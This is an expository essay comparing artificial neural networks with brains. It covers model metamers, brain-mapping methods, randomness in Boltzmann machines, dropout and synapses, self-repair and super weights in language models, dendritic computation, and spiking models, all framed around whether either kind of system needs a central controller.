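Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They started with an image of random noise and, keeping the network's weights fixed, adjusted the pixels step by step until the activations in a chosen layer nearly matched those for a real photograph, such as one of a dog. All the later layers then matched too, since they receive only what that layer passes on, and the network classified the altered noise as a dog.

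People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could usually recognise the ones made from early layers. Those from late layers often looked like noise, and people's accuracy on them fell close to chance. Accuracy fell in this way for all ten standard image networks in the study, including those that had ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting brain responses. It also fell for networks trained without labels and for two networks that recognised spoken words.

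A network can predict IT well and still fail this test because researchers normally fit and score its predictions on ordinary pictures. Those pictures don't include noise that produces the same activations in the network as a picture of a dog, so the score doesn't measure how the brain and the network would each respond to such noise. Other networks also tended to fail to recognise the metamers that people couldn't recognise, which suggests that each network ignores some differences for reasons specific to that network.

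Feather and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes networks more human in this respect. In this method, a program keeps finding small changes to images that fool the network and trains the network to classify the changed images correctly. People recognised metamers from networks trained this way much more often, but still less often than natural images.

One objection to the test is that it has no human baseline. Nobody can make a metamer for one person's inferior temporal cortex (IT) and show it to someone else, because that would require access to the activity of the whole area. Two people's brains may well ignore somewhat different features of an image, but it would be surprising if an image that one person saw as a dog looked like static to another.

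### How flexible the map should be

If linear maps are too flexible, a stricter option is to match each network unit to a single neuron. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice of map should depend on what is needed to match neural responses between real animals. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that still maps responses between animals as accurately as possible. They argue that a network should have to match a brain using only those functions.

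To see what such functions might look like, they first compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Linear maps worked only moderately well between the activations of corresponding layers. They worked much better between the net inputs, before each unit applied its activation function. Thobani and colleagues therefore tried a map with three steps:

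predicted activations = f(A · f⁻¹(x))

The map takes one network's activations, undoes the activation function, applies a fitted linear map and then applies the activation function again. It predicted the second network's activations better than plain regression did, and was also better at distinguishing one layer from another. An approximate version beat regression on recordings from 31 mice. On human brain scans regression did best, perhaps because the scans are too coarse to show the effect.

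One-to-one matching did badly in all these tests, even though it is a stricter method. Because it failed to match the same area in two different animals, it was also poor at telling different areas apart.

A more useful change was to map in both directions, from network to brain and from brain to network. Suppose a network represents everything that the inferior temporal cortex (IT) does, but also has 500 units that detect watermarks. A regression from the network to the brain can still score perfectly by giving those units zero weight, but a regression from the brain to the network will fail to predict them. When Thobani and colleagues mapped human brain scans onto several networks, they found large differences between networks that had scored almost equally well in the network-to-brain direction. The best match was a network whose training took account of units' relative positions as well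 as what they do.

This is a good answer to the complaint that linear maps cannot distinguish between models. However, researchers record only a sample of an animal's neurons, so predictions in the reverse direction, from neurons to a network's units, may fail simply because the electrodes missed the relevant cells.

Feather and colleagues, in their paper on the NeuroAI Turing Test, offer a different defence. They argue that if many networks get nearly full marks, the test may be too easy, and more complex images and tasks should rule some of them out. They add that a flexible method should produce good scores everywhere, yet the best networks still fall well short of the brain-to-brain score in hearing and language. Some evidence suggests that harder tests help. In *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* (2026), a network with feedback, trained to predict its own upcoming input, captured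 the responses of visual neurons better than rival models did.

### Whether all good networks converge

The networks might also score similarly because they learn the same things. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models converge on a single representation of the world as they grow and train on more data.

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined more than 200,000 dimensions, or independent patterns of activation, in networks with different designs, tasks and starting weights. Most were specific to one network and had no counterpart in the human brain. A small set recurred across networks and matched the brain closely. Keeping fewer than ten of these dimensions in each network preserved nearly all of its similarity to the brain.

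Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, found that the dimensions most widely shared among 162 models tended to group images by concepts such as animals or food. Models with more of these dimensions predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) better, with a correlation of 0.74, and the type of architecture had no reliable effect. Yet even the most widely shared dimension scored only 0.54 on a scale where 1 would mean that every model had it.

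Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, think claims of universality are premature. "Umwelt" means the world as a particular animal perceives it. A bee's includes ultraviolet light but not red. On their hypothesis, a system's representations depend on its senses, body, goals and surroundings, and two systems have similar representations only to the extent that these overlap. They point out that people took the photographs used to train nearly all these networks, named the categories and chose the tasks. The networks may resemble one another, and us, because their training reflects the human world.

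Some results from Mahner and colleagues fit this view. A network trained only on faces scored 0.056 on average, about half the score of similar networks trained on varied objects. Networks trained on single narrow tasks also scored low. The two sides partly agree, though. Bosch and colleagues allow that some representations may be common to all animals, and Mahner and colleagues call the convergence far from complete. The evidence so far supports convergence among networks trained on human pictures. A better test of universality would be to train networks on something like a bat's echoes and check whether they still resemble a human visual cortex.

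### What a match can reveal about control

The vision work is the most informative about where organisation comes from. Engineers designed the layers and copied the weights across the image, but nobody assigned units to faces or chairs or trained the networks to resemble IT. Yamins and colleagues concluded that neither the layered design nor good performance was enough on its own to produce the resemblance. This supports the connectionists' belief that brain-like organisation can emerge through learning, although an overall measure of success still directed that learning.

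The comparison provides much less evidence about whether one part directs the others. The monkeys in the 2014 study had no choice to make and only kept their eyes still while each image appeared for a tenth of a second. The researchers averaged the spikes over a similar period, which discarded any information in their timing. The comparison uses only recordings, so it can show that IT and a network's top layer contain similar information, but not what determines how either system uses that information.

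Suppose an engineer attached a program to the network's top layer to make the network name animals on some trials and vehicles on others. The program would be a fairly central controller, but the network's score against IT would stay the same because it depends only on the activations that the program reads. Similarly, IT could produce the same signals whether or not the brain has a central executive.

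A comparison can even miss part of what goes on inside the layer it measures. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that learned two tasks from a set of on-off inputs. The easy task was to report the value of one input, and the hard one was to report whether the sum of four others was odd. The network did both correctly on new examples, but the easy answer accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in its last hidden layer, and the hard answer for only about 5 per cent. Representational similarity analysis rated this network as very similar to one that had learned only the easy task. A signal that selected between behaviours could be overlooked in the same way if it made up only a small part of the activity.

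The same problem affects the brain-to-brain standard. Lampinen and colleagues found that networks trained on several hard tasks could match one another less well than they matched networks trained only on easy tasks. A model could therefore predict a monkey's brain activity as well as another monkey's brain does and still lack something that both monkeys compute.

The match is also much weaker in the dorsomedial frontal cortex, a region closer to where researchers usually look for an executive. Feather and colleagues report that, in monkeys, the best networks predict the activity of neurons there far less accurately than another monkey's brain does.

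## Random firing, dropout and unreliable synapses

The vision studies treated the random variation in a neuron's responses as a nuisance to average away. But some artificial networks work better because their units behave randomly, and much of the brain's randomness comes from synapses that often fail to pass on a spike. Whether the unreliability of individual parts means that no single part can be in charge depends on what the randomness does.

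### Random units in a Boltzmann machine

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network of threshold units in which every connection has the same weight in both directions. Each state of the network, meaning each pattern of units on and off, has a number called its energy:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ − Σ bᵢsᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off, wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and bᵢ is a fixed amount added to unit i's net input. The first sum counts each pair of units once. Turning a unit on changes the energy by minus its net input. A threshold unit turns on only if its net input is positive, so updates never raise the energy, and the network stops when no change to a single unit would lower it.

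But the network may stop in a poor state. Suppose two units, each with b = −1, are joined by a weight of 3. The energy is 0 with both units off, 1 with one on, and −1 with both on. If the network starts with both off, each unit has a net input of −1 and stays off. Reaching the lowest-energy state takes two changes, but the first would raise the energy, so the network never gets there.

The Boltzmann machine, which Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski described in 1985, uses stochastic units instead. At a temperature of 1, a unit with a net input of −1 turns on with probability 0.27. Once it is on, the other unit's net input is 3 − 1 = 2, so that unit turns on with probability 0.88. The network can also leave the best state. Over a long run, the time it spends in each state is proportional to exp(−E/T), so it spends 61 per cent of the time with both units on, 22 per cent with both off and 17 per cent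 with only one on.

Lowering the temperature, T, makes the network more likely to end up in the best state but slower to get there. At T = 0.25 it would eventually spend 98 per cent of its time with both units on, but from the starting state each unit has only a 1.8 per cent chance of turning on at each update. The usual compromise is to start at a high temperature and lower it slowly, a method called simulated annealing.

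Neither unit controls the other, but all the units share one temperature, which a program outside the network normally sets. That temperature determines how freely the whole network explores, even though every unit behaves randomly.

### Where chance enters a language model

In a language model, most of the randomness comes at the very end. The model produces a score z for every possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

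p(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

A program then draws a token at random using these probabilities. With only two candidates, scored 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73 at a temperature of 1. For two candidates, softmax is the same as the formula for a stochastic unit, with the difference between the scores as the net input. A very high temperature makes all tokens about equally likely, and a temperature near zero makes the program pick the top token almost every time.

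The computation before that step is not random, so the same text and weights give the same scores, apart from small rounding differences. The random draw can still have large effects, because the chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one. If the first word of an answer is "No" instead of "Yes", the model continues from "No".

A few researchers have reintroduced randomness into the network. In *Stochastic activations* (2025), Lomeli, Douze and colleagues at Meta worked with language models of 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. They started from a choice between two activation functions, ReLU and SiLU. ReLU outputs zero for any negative net input, which saves computing time because later steps can skip the zeros. But because the output is flat there, backpropagation cannot determine how to change the unit's weights, and some units stop learning. SiLU multiplies the net input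 by the logistic function of that input, so −1 gives −0.27. Models train better with SiLU, but it produces few zeros.

Lomeli and colleagues applied either ReLU or SiLU at random whenever a unit's net input was negative. In one version, they switched to ReLU alone for the last 5 per cent of training. The larger model trained this way averaged 0.509 across twelve benchmarks, compared with 0.486 using only ReLU and 0.515 using only SiLU. With 90 per cent of its activations at zero, it ran about 1.65 times as fast on an ordinary processor. When they instead kept the random choice between functions while the model was in use, it still averaged 0.505. This also gave varied answers to the same question without drawing tokens at random. The method worked better than ordinary sampling on one set of questions and worse on another.

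They also point out that if a random gate passes on its net input with a probability given by the logistic function of that input, and otherwise outputs zero, its average output is exactly SiLU. SiLU is a standard activation function in today's language models and is fully predictable. In preliminary experiments, the random gate itself did not work very well.

Random units can also be used to measure a network's uncertainty. Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, trained image networks whose units switched at random between two activation functions, and kept the switching on after training. They ran each image through the network five times, averaged the answers, and used the disagreement between runs as the measure of uncertainty. In a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, this measure ranked an unfamiliar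 kind of image as more uncertain than a familiar one about 95 per cent of the time. The figure for a group of five separately trained networks was 92 per cent. On a harder set of photographs, however, the five networks classified 70.5 per cent correctly and the random one 66.9 per cent. The method has not yet been shown to work for language models.

### How dropout works

The best-known use of randomness in artificial networks is dropout, which Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced as a remedy for overfitting. A network overfits when it learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. With dropout, the training program goes through these steps for each example:

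1. It sets each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) to zero with probability 0.5.
2. It runs the example through the units that are left and computes the loss.
3. It uses backpropagation to change the weights that took part.
4. It restores all the units and makes a new random selection for the next example.

After training, all the units stay on. Each unit then receives about twice as much input as it did during training, so the program halves the weights. For example, suppose four units, each with an activation of 1, connect to a fifth with a weight of 0.5. During training, about two of the four are on in a typical pass, so the fifth unit receives an average input of 1. With all four on, it would receive 2, and halving the weights brings this back to 1.

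Many software libraries now rescale during training instead. They divide each surviving activation by the probability of survival, as Bhumbra (2020) explains in *Quantal synaptic dilution enhances sparse encoding and dropout regularisation in deep networks*. At a dropout rate of 0.1, this multiplies the survivors by 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and the network needs no correction later.

Dropout helped a lot at the time. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best published result for an ordinary network without special tricks was 160 errors. Hinton and colleagues cut this to about 130 by dropping hidden units and limiting the size of the weights, and to about 110 by also dropping a fifth of the pixels. On photographs in 1,000 categories, dropout in one layer reduced the error rate from 48.6 to 42.4 per cent.

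They gave two explanations for why dropout works. One is that a unit can't come to depend on particular other units to correct its errors, because those units may be missing next time. They compared this to a theory about the role of sex in evolution, which holds that reshuffling genes breaks up sets that are useful only in combination. The other is that dropout trains an enormous number of networks at once. Each selection of units is a different network, but they all share the same weights. The full network, with its weights halved, roughly averages their predictions.

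If the first explanation is right, dropout should favour redundancy. Suppose only one unit detects wheels. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the network has no wheel detector on half of its training passes. If three units each detect wheels, it has none on only one pass in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The training loss tends to be higher when the detector is missing, so training favours weights that spread wheel detection over several units. This redundancy uses up capacity, since two of those three units could otherwise have detected something else. At a rate of 0.1 the pressure towards redundancy is weaker, because a lone detector is missing on only a tenth of passes.

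### Synapses that often fail

When a spike reaches the end of an axon, calcium flows in and may cause a small packet of transmitter to empty into the gap between the cells. Often no packet is released, so the next cell gets nothing. Bhumbra describes a connection using three numbers: the number of contacts (n), the release probability at each (p), and the size of the response to a single packet (q). The mean response to a spike is their product, npq.

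If the contacts release independently, the standard deviation of the response is q√(np(1 − p)). Dividing by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, which measures variability relative to the average:

CV = √((1 − p)/(np))

With one contact and a release probability of 0.3, the coefficient is √(0.7/0.3), or 1.53, so the typical deviation is larger than the mean. With 100 such contacts, the coefficient falls to 0.15. The same formula applies to dropout. At a survival probability of 0.5, the coefficient is 1 for a single wheel detector and 0.58 for three copies.

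Two neurons in the cortex usually share only a handful of contacts, so averaging over 100 contacts generally requires many neurons to fire together. Averaging also removes only variation that is independent from one contact to the next. If something shifted the release probability at all 100 contacts at once, the total response would shift too.

*Continuous Dropout* (2019) claims a strong analogy between dropout and the firing patterns of neurons in the brain. Synaptic failure is more like a variant called DropConnect, which sets individual weights to zero instead of whole units. A failure at one synapse doesn't silence the neuron, because the same spike may get through at the neuron's other synapses. There are other differences too:

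| | Dropout | Synaptic failure |
|---|---|---|
| What goes silent | A whole unit | A single contact |
| When it happens | Usually only in training | All the time |
| Its probability | Usually fixed by an engineer | Varies between synapses and can change |

The last difference may matter most. Release probabilities vary widely between synapses, and Bhumbra cites recordings from one layer of the visual cortex in which stronger synapses also tended to be more reliable, with a correlation of up to 0.89 between release probability and the size of the response. He built both features into a version of dropout by giving each unit its own survival probability and amplifying the more reliable units. This cut the test loss from 0.072 to 0.061 in a small network for recognising digits, but in a larger network for photographs the error rate only fell from 4.95 to 4.87 per cent.

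### Why a brain might use unreliable synapses

One possibility is that synaptic failure does the same job as the random units in a Boltzmann machine. Neftci, Pedroni and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic Synapses Enable Efficient Brain-Inspired Learning Machines*, built a similar network in which the units were predictable and the connections failed at random. In their equations, a quantity that depends on the transmission probability p takes the place of 1/T:

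β = √(p/(2(1 − p)))

Raising p from 0.3 to 0.9 increases β from 0.46 to 2.12, which is roughly like cooling a Boltzmann machine to less than a quarter of its former temperature. A version with simulated spiking neurons learned to recognise handwritten digits with an error rate of 4.4 per cent, better than a comparable Boltzmann machine. Most of its connections were redundant, since the error rate stayed below 5 per cent after Neftci and colleagues removed the weakest 80 per cent and briefly retrained the network. These simulations show that unreliable synapses can supply useful randomness, but not that the brain uses them that way.

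A second explanation is that unreliable synapses save energy. Neftci and colleagues cite a 2002 paper in which William Levy and Robert Baxter argued that synaptic failures do this without reducing the information that the receiving neuron passes on. Releasing transmitter and responding to it both use energy, so a synapse that releases on only 30 per cent of spikes uses less than one that releases on every spike. The receiving neuron adds up thousands of inputs and can only output a spike or no spike, so most of the detail in those inputs would be lost anyway. This is a plausible theoretical argument that failures could be beneficial, but it leaves open whether brains evolved unreliable synapses to save energy or simply couldn't build better ones that used so little.

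On the Bayesian account, synaptic failures are useful because they let the brain represent uncertainty. If a network with unreliable connections processes the same input many times, it produces a range of predictions, and their spread shows how uncertain they are. This is the same idea as running an image five times through a network with random activation functions. McKee, Crandell and colleagues argue in *Adaptive Synaptic Failure Enables Sampling from Posterior Predictive Distributions in the Brain* (2022) that this sampling works properly only if the transmission probabilities are tuned to what the network has learned.

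They distinguish two sources of uncertainty. A novice at catching balls doesn't know how balls usually fly, and practice reduces that uncertainty, but even an expert can't predict a gust of wind. In their model, a connection's weight reflects how often a particular output neuron has won the competition to respond when a particular input neuron was active. If it has won 3 times out of 4, the estimated weight is 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.19. If it has won 300 times out of 400, the estimate is the same but the standard deviation is only 0.02.

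To represent the first kind of uncertainty, they choose a transmission probability φ that makes random failures reproduce both the mean and the variance of the weight. This gives

φ = mean² / (mean² + variance)

The value of φ is 0.94 for 3 wins out of 4 and 0.999 for 300 out of 400, so the connection becomes more reliable with experience. For a weak connection with 1 win in 10 trials, φ is only 0.55. McKee and colleagues use a second formula for uncertainty that comes from chance events, such as a gust of wind, and combine the two to produce the full range of predictions.

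This part of the model makes stronger connections more reliable, which matches the correlation in the visual cortex. But this is weak support, because strong synapses could also be reliable for mechanical reasons, such as having more packets ready to release. The rest of the evidence comes from simulations of a simple network in which few neurons are active at a time. A better test would measure release probabilities in an animal while it learns and check whether they change as the formulas predict. Both accounts could be true, since a synapse might save energy by failing and still fail more often where the brain is less certain.

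### Why language models stopped using dropout

The brain's synapses remain unreliable, but developers of large language models have mostly stopped using dropout. GPT-2 and other early models used a rate of 0.1, whereas the reports on later ones such as Llama don't mention dropout. The main reason for the change is that a large model usually goes through its training text only once, so it has little opportunity to overfit.

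Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether language models should be trained without dropout when they go through their training text only once. They trained BERT-base, which fills in missing words, and two sizes of Pythia, which predict the next token and have 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, with dropout rates of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The models trained without dropout had a lower loss on new text. Without dropout, Pythia was also better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and BERT was better at answering questions about a passage. Using dropout for only the first 35 per cent of training was also worse than not using it.

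Liu and colleagues also tested for the redundancy that dropout should produce, by editing facts stored in BERT. One editing method, which alters the weights, succeeded more often in models trained without dropout. They suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit may miss some of them. This explanation fits the wheel example, but the evidence for it is indirect because they didn't find or count the copies. A second method, which alters activations, worked equally well with and without dropout.

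In *Don't Drop Dropout* (September 2026), Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues argued for a different kind of dropout, which skips whole layers. A transformer can tolerate this during training because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so if a layer is skipped, the stream passes to the next one unchanged. Skipping layers also saves computing time, which dropping scattered units usually doesn't.

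After more than 2,400 training runs, they recommend skipping later layers more often than earlier ones, and reducing the rate to zero by the end of training. In a model with 906 million parameters, skipping every layer at a constant rate of 0.1 raised the loss by 1.3 per cent, while the recommended schedule saved just as much computing and raised it by only 0.1 per cent. Their largest model, with 8.2 billion parameters, needed 25 per cent less computing, though they didn't train a full version for comparison. Their results don't contradict those of Liu and colleagues, who dropped scattered units instead of layers, because the simplest constant dropout made models worse in both studies.

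The most striking difference appeared when they skipped every other layer after training in two models with 3.9 billion parameters, one trained with layer dropout and one without. With all layers in place, the two models had almost equal losses of 1.745 and 1.732. With half the layers skipped, the loss was 2.129 for the model trained with layer dropout and 6.446 for the other. These last two losses correspond to the uncertainty of choosing the next token from about 8 and 630 equally likely options, respectively.

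An ordinary language model spreads its knowledge over many layers, but it collapses if half of them are removed. Its performance declines gradually under such damage only if its training included the same sort of damage. This counts against part of what connectionists expected from distributed networks, since Rumelhart and McClelland thought that performance would decline gradually as units were lost.

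### Self-repair and super weights

Models tolerate smaller damage surprisingly well even when trained without dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without any dropout. They gave it 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). For each statement, they disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave for a different statement, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's preferred answer.

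In their main examples, disabling one attention layer caused a later one to contribute more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when old ones were cut off. Less obviously, some late layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer lowered it less when that answer had less support. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score, so disabling a layer that had been adding 10 points would lower the final score by only about 3.

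Earlier researchers had found backup heads in GPT-2 and guessed that dropout was responsible. The Hydra effect shows that backups can form without dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would reward backups much as dropout does, but they didn't test this.

Later work suggests that some of what looks like repair is how layers normally interact. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in undamaged models. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly cancelled what the previous one had added. This is unlikely to be chance,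 because two random vectors with 4,096 dimensions would almost never score below −0.1.

When researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Removing a layer therefore also removes the part of the next layer's output that corrected for it. Suppose a layer adds 4 points to a score and the next layer normally subtracts 1 in response. Disabling the first layer lowers the score by 3 instead of 4, even though no other layer has taken over its work.

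The cancelling is learned during training. In one model, it was absent 5 per cent of the way through and had appeared by 21 per cent. It was also missing from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, and Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link its absence to the use of dropout in those designs. That would make sense if Hinton and colleagues were right that dropout stops units from relying on others to correct their mistakes. But two families of models are too few to show that dropout is the cause, since they differ from the other five in many ways.

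At the other extreme, one weight can be indispensable. In 2024, Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported that setting one carefully chosen weight to zero in a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama left it unable to produce sensible text and reduced its accuracy on multiple-choice questions to about the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did far less harm. They called the indispensable weights super weights and found at most a handful in each model they examined. The one they removed from Llama is in an early layer, where it helps produce an enormous activation that persists through the later layers.

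Self-repair and super weights are compatible because they involve different kinds of damage. Other layers can make up for a missing contribution to one answer if they carry similar information. But many later layers seem to need the huge activation that a super weight produces, whatever the text is about, and no other part supplies it. Graceful degradation concerns random damage, and losing one weight at random would almost certainly do no harm. However, an average over random damage can hide a part that the whole system depends on.

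A super weight is a poor candidate for a controller, though, because it is a fixed number that takes in no information. Like the power cord in the radio comparison, it is needed for the system to work but doesn't select between behaviours. The layers that compensate for their neighbours are slightly better candidates, since they respond to what another part has done. But each responds to what is already in the residual stream, and neither study found a part that supervises the repairs.

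### Why randomness doesn't rule out a controller

The argument that unreliable parts rule out a central controller fails, first because a reliable whole can consist of unreliable parts. Suppose 101 neurons choose between two actions by majority vote, and each independently votes for the better one only 60 per cent of the time. The group will choose correctly about 98 per cent of the time. With the right connections to the rest of the brain, such a group could serve as a central controller.

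A controller can also use chance deliberately. A football coach who tosses a coin to decide which way a player should aim a penalty is still in charge, and the toss is useful because the goalkeeper can't predict the result. The program that draws a language model's next token is a less clear case. It makes the final choice, but it uses only the network's scores, which already set the odds, so it is more like a random switch than a controller.

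The amount of randomness can be centrally controlled. Every unit in a Boltzmann machine uses the same temperature, and an engineer decides how often a model skips its layers during training. Something similar could happen in a brain if a chemical changed the release probability of many synapses in a region at once. According to the equations of Neftci and colleagues, this would work much like changing the temperature of a Boltzmann machine. Each synapse would still fail at random, but the chemical would control the amount of randomness across the region.

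Nor does a lack of randomness imply a controller. A flock of birds could follow completely fixed rules and still have no leader.

Randomness makes it harder for a system to depend on one part. If any unit may be missing on the next pass, a network that relies on a single unit will keep failing, so training with dropout tends to spread each job across many units. This works against a controller made of one unit but doesn't prevent one made of a few hundred, because about half of them would still be active on any given pass.

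## Spikes, dendrites and chemical signals: what a wiring diagram leaves out

Even a synapse that never failed would carry a different kind of signal from the one that passes between artificial units. An artificial unit passes on a number, often one of the 65,536 values that 16 bits allow, and in many designs that number can be negative. Most neurons in vertebrate brains can send only spikes, and a neuron's spikes are all much alike. A wiring diagram shows which neurons those spikes can reach, but not how the receiving cell combines them or which chemicals are spreading between the cells at the time.

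Chemical signals matter most for the question of central control. Rumelhart and McClelland suspected that these signals can switch a network between tasks. If they can, a brain could have a kind of control signal that a map of its synapses would not show.

### Firing rates and timing

A neuron's firing rate is the nearest equivalent of a unit's activation, but it takes time to measure. Suppose a neuron fires at random at an average of 20 spikes a second. In 50 milliseconds it produces one spike on average, but it has an exp(−1), or 37 per cent, chance of producing none. If the rate doubles to 40, the average rises to two spikes, but the chance of none is still 14 per cent. A cell receiving only this input could not reliably distinguish the two rates in that time.

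The brain could distinguish firing rates quickly by using more neurons. A hundred neurons firing at 20 spikes a second produce about 100 spikes in 50 milliseconds, give or take 10. At 40 spikes a second they produce about 200, give or take 14. This works only if the neurons' random variation is mostly independent. A group of neurons may therefore be a better match for one unit in an artificial network than a single neuron is, at least when the signal has to be fast.

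The exact timing of spikes can carry more information than their number. If a receiving cell can distinguish times one millisecond apart, a single spike in a 50-millisecond window can arrive at any of 50 different times, whereas a count records only that there was one spike. The receiver needs a reference point for the timing, such as a spike from another neuron. In 2008 Tim Gollisch and Markus Meister found that some cells in the salamander's retina signal the details of a briefly flashed image by the relative timing of their first spikes.

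Researchers still disagree about how much the cortex relies on precise spike timing. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* reports that networks trained to recognise speech could predict spike counts in squirrel monkeys' auditory cortex over windows as short as 20 milliseconds. At some recording sites, they accounted for essentially all the variance that any model could explain. But a count discards the order of spikes within each window, so this result can't rule out a code that depends on finer timing.

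### Excitation and inhibition

Training can give a unit any mixture of positive and negative weights, whereas most neurons in the cortex either only excite or only inhibit other cells. An excitatory neuron can inhibit a cell only by exciting an inhibitory neuron that connects to it, which adds a short delay. About a fifth of the neurons in the mammalian cortex are inhibitory.

The rule has exceptions, so a diagram that recorded every synapse could still have some of the signs wrong. The sign of a connection also depends on the receiving cell. Acetylcholine usually excites, but in the worm *C. elegans* the neuron SAAD uses it to inhibit the sensory neuron OLL, because OLL's acetylcholine receptor lets in chloride. Another pair of worm neurons has what it needs for inhibition through one chemical, but the first neuron excites the second through a different one.

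### How much one neuron can compute

Much of the processing in a neuron's dendrites depends on NMDA receptors, which are present at many of the synapses there. These receptors open fully only if transmitter arrives when the local voltage is already raised. Several inputs that arrive close together on one branch can therefore have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

Suppose a neuron has two branches, with synapses a₁ and a₂ on one and b₁ and b₂ on the other. Two inputs on the same branch make it fire, but one input on each branch does not. No single threshold unit can do this. The weights of a₁ and a₂ would have to total more than the threshold, and so would those of b₁ and b₂, so all four would total more than twice the threshold. But the weights of a₁ and b₁ must not total more than the threshold, and neither must those of a₂ and b₂, so the same four weights would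 total at most twice the threshold. A small network with one hidden unit for each branch can do it.

Some dendrites produce electrical pulses that are largest when the input only just reaches the threshold and smaller when the input is stronger. Such a branch can respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together, a function known as XOR that a single threshold unit cannot compute. Patel and colleagues add that branches rich in NMDA receptors can distinguish the order in which inputs arrive, which an artificial network would normally need extra layers to do.

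In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how many layers an artificial neural network needs to imitate a single neuron. They gave random patterns of input spikes to a detailed simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, and trained networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, one hidden layer was enough.

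The number of layers needed depends partly on how closely the network has to imitate the neuron. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review of research on dendrites, Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel found in 2003 that two layers could predict a neuron's firing rate averaged over time. Beniaguev and colleagues tried to predict the timing of individual spikes, which is harder. Their best-known network had seven layers, but *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that four layers performed almost as well.

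The number of weights is an even worse measure of a neuron's complexity. The seven-layer network had 9.2 million parameters, while *Parallel functional architectures* describes a four-layer version with 31 million. The four-layer version had more mainly because it used time steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1, not because the neuron was more complicated.

These results still undermine the idea that one neuron is equivalent to one artificial unit. A typical cortical neuron probably does processing that would take a small network of such units, so counting neurons or synapses understates what a brain can compute. A few hundred cortical neurons could combine information in ways that would take far more artificial units, so a central controller, if the brain has one, need not be large to make complicated choices.

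### Language models that use spikes

Engineers have also built networks from units that spike. Each unit adds up its input over several time steps, sends a pulse when the total passes a threshold, and then resets. The main attraction is saving energy, because on a chip designed for spikes, a part that receives no pulse does almost no work.

Spiking networks are harder to train because a spike is all or none. A tiny change to a weight usually doesn't change the output, so backpropagation calculates a slope of zero, which doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower the weight. The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient. The network still uses spikes to compute its output, but the training program calculates the slopes as if each unit had a smooth activation function.

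SpikeGPT, a spiking language model from 2023, had only about 216 million parameters. In September 2025 a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, in versions with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. The group converted an existing transformer, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, rather than training a new one from scratch. They gave it a form of attention that needs less computation and trained it further. Its spiking scheme turns each activation into a whole number of spikes, and about 69 per cent of the resulting signals are zero. The group ran it on ordinary graphics processors, which gain little from those zeros, so most of the energy saving depends on hardware the group did not use.

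SpikingBrain shows that a large language model can work with spikes, but not that it benefits from them as a brain might. Its spikes represent rounded activations, so it makes little use of precise timing. Some of the saving is also possible without spikes. Lomeli and colleagues used random activation functions to train models in which 90 per cent of activations were zero, and those models still passed ordinary numbers rather than spikes. Kimi K3 and the other leading models of 2026 whose designs are public also pass ordinary numbers.

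### The worm with a complete wiring diagram

*C. elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long. The typical adult has 302 neurons, and biologists have traced the connections of every one with electron microscopes. Most of its neurons signal with graded voltages instead of spikes, probably because the signals travel only short distances. Simulations of the worm, such as the one in *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026), therefore give each neuron a continuous value much like a unit's activation.

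That makes the worm a good test of how much a wiring diagram can explain. Most of its neurons don't spike and its connections have been completely mapped, so it is about as close to an artificial network as a nervous system gets. If the diagram were enough, a researcher should be able to use it to predict how activity in one neuron affects the others.

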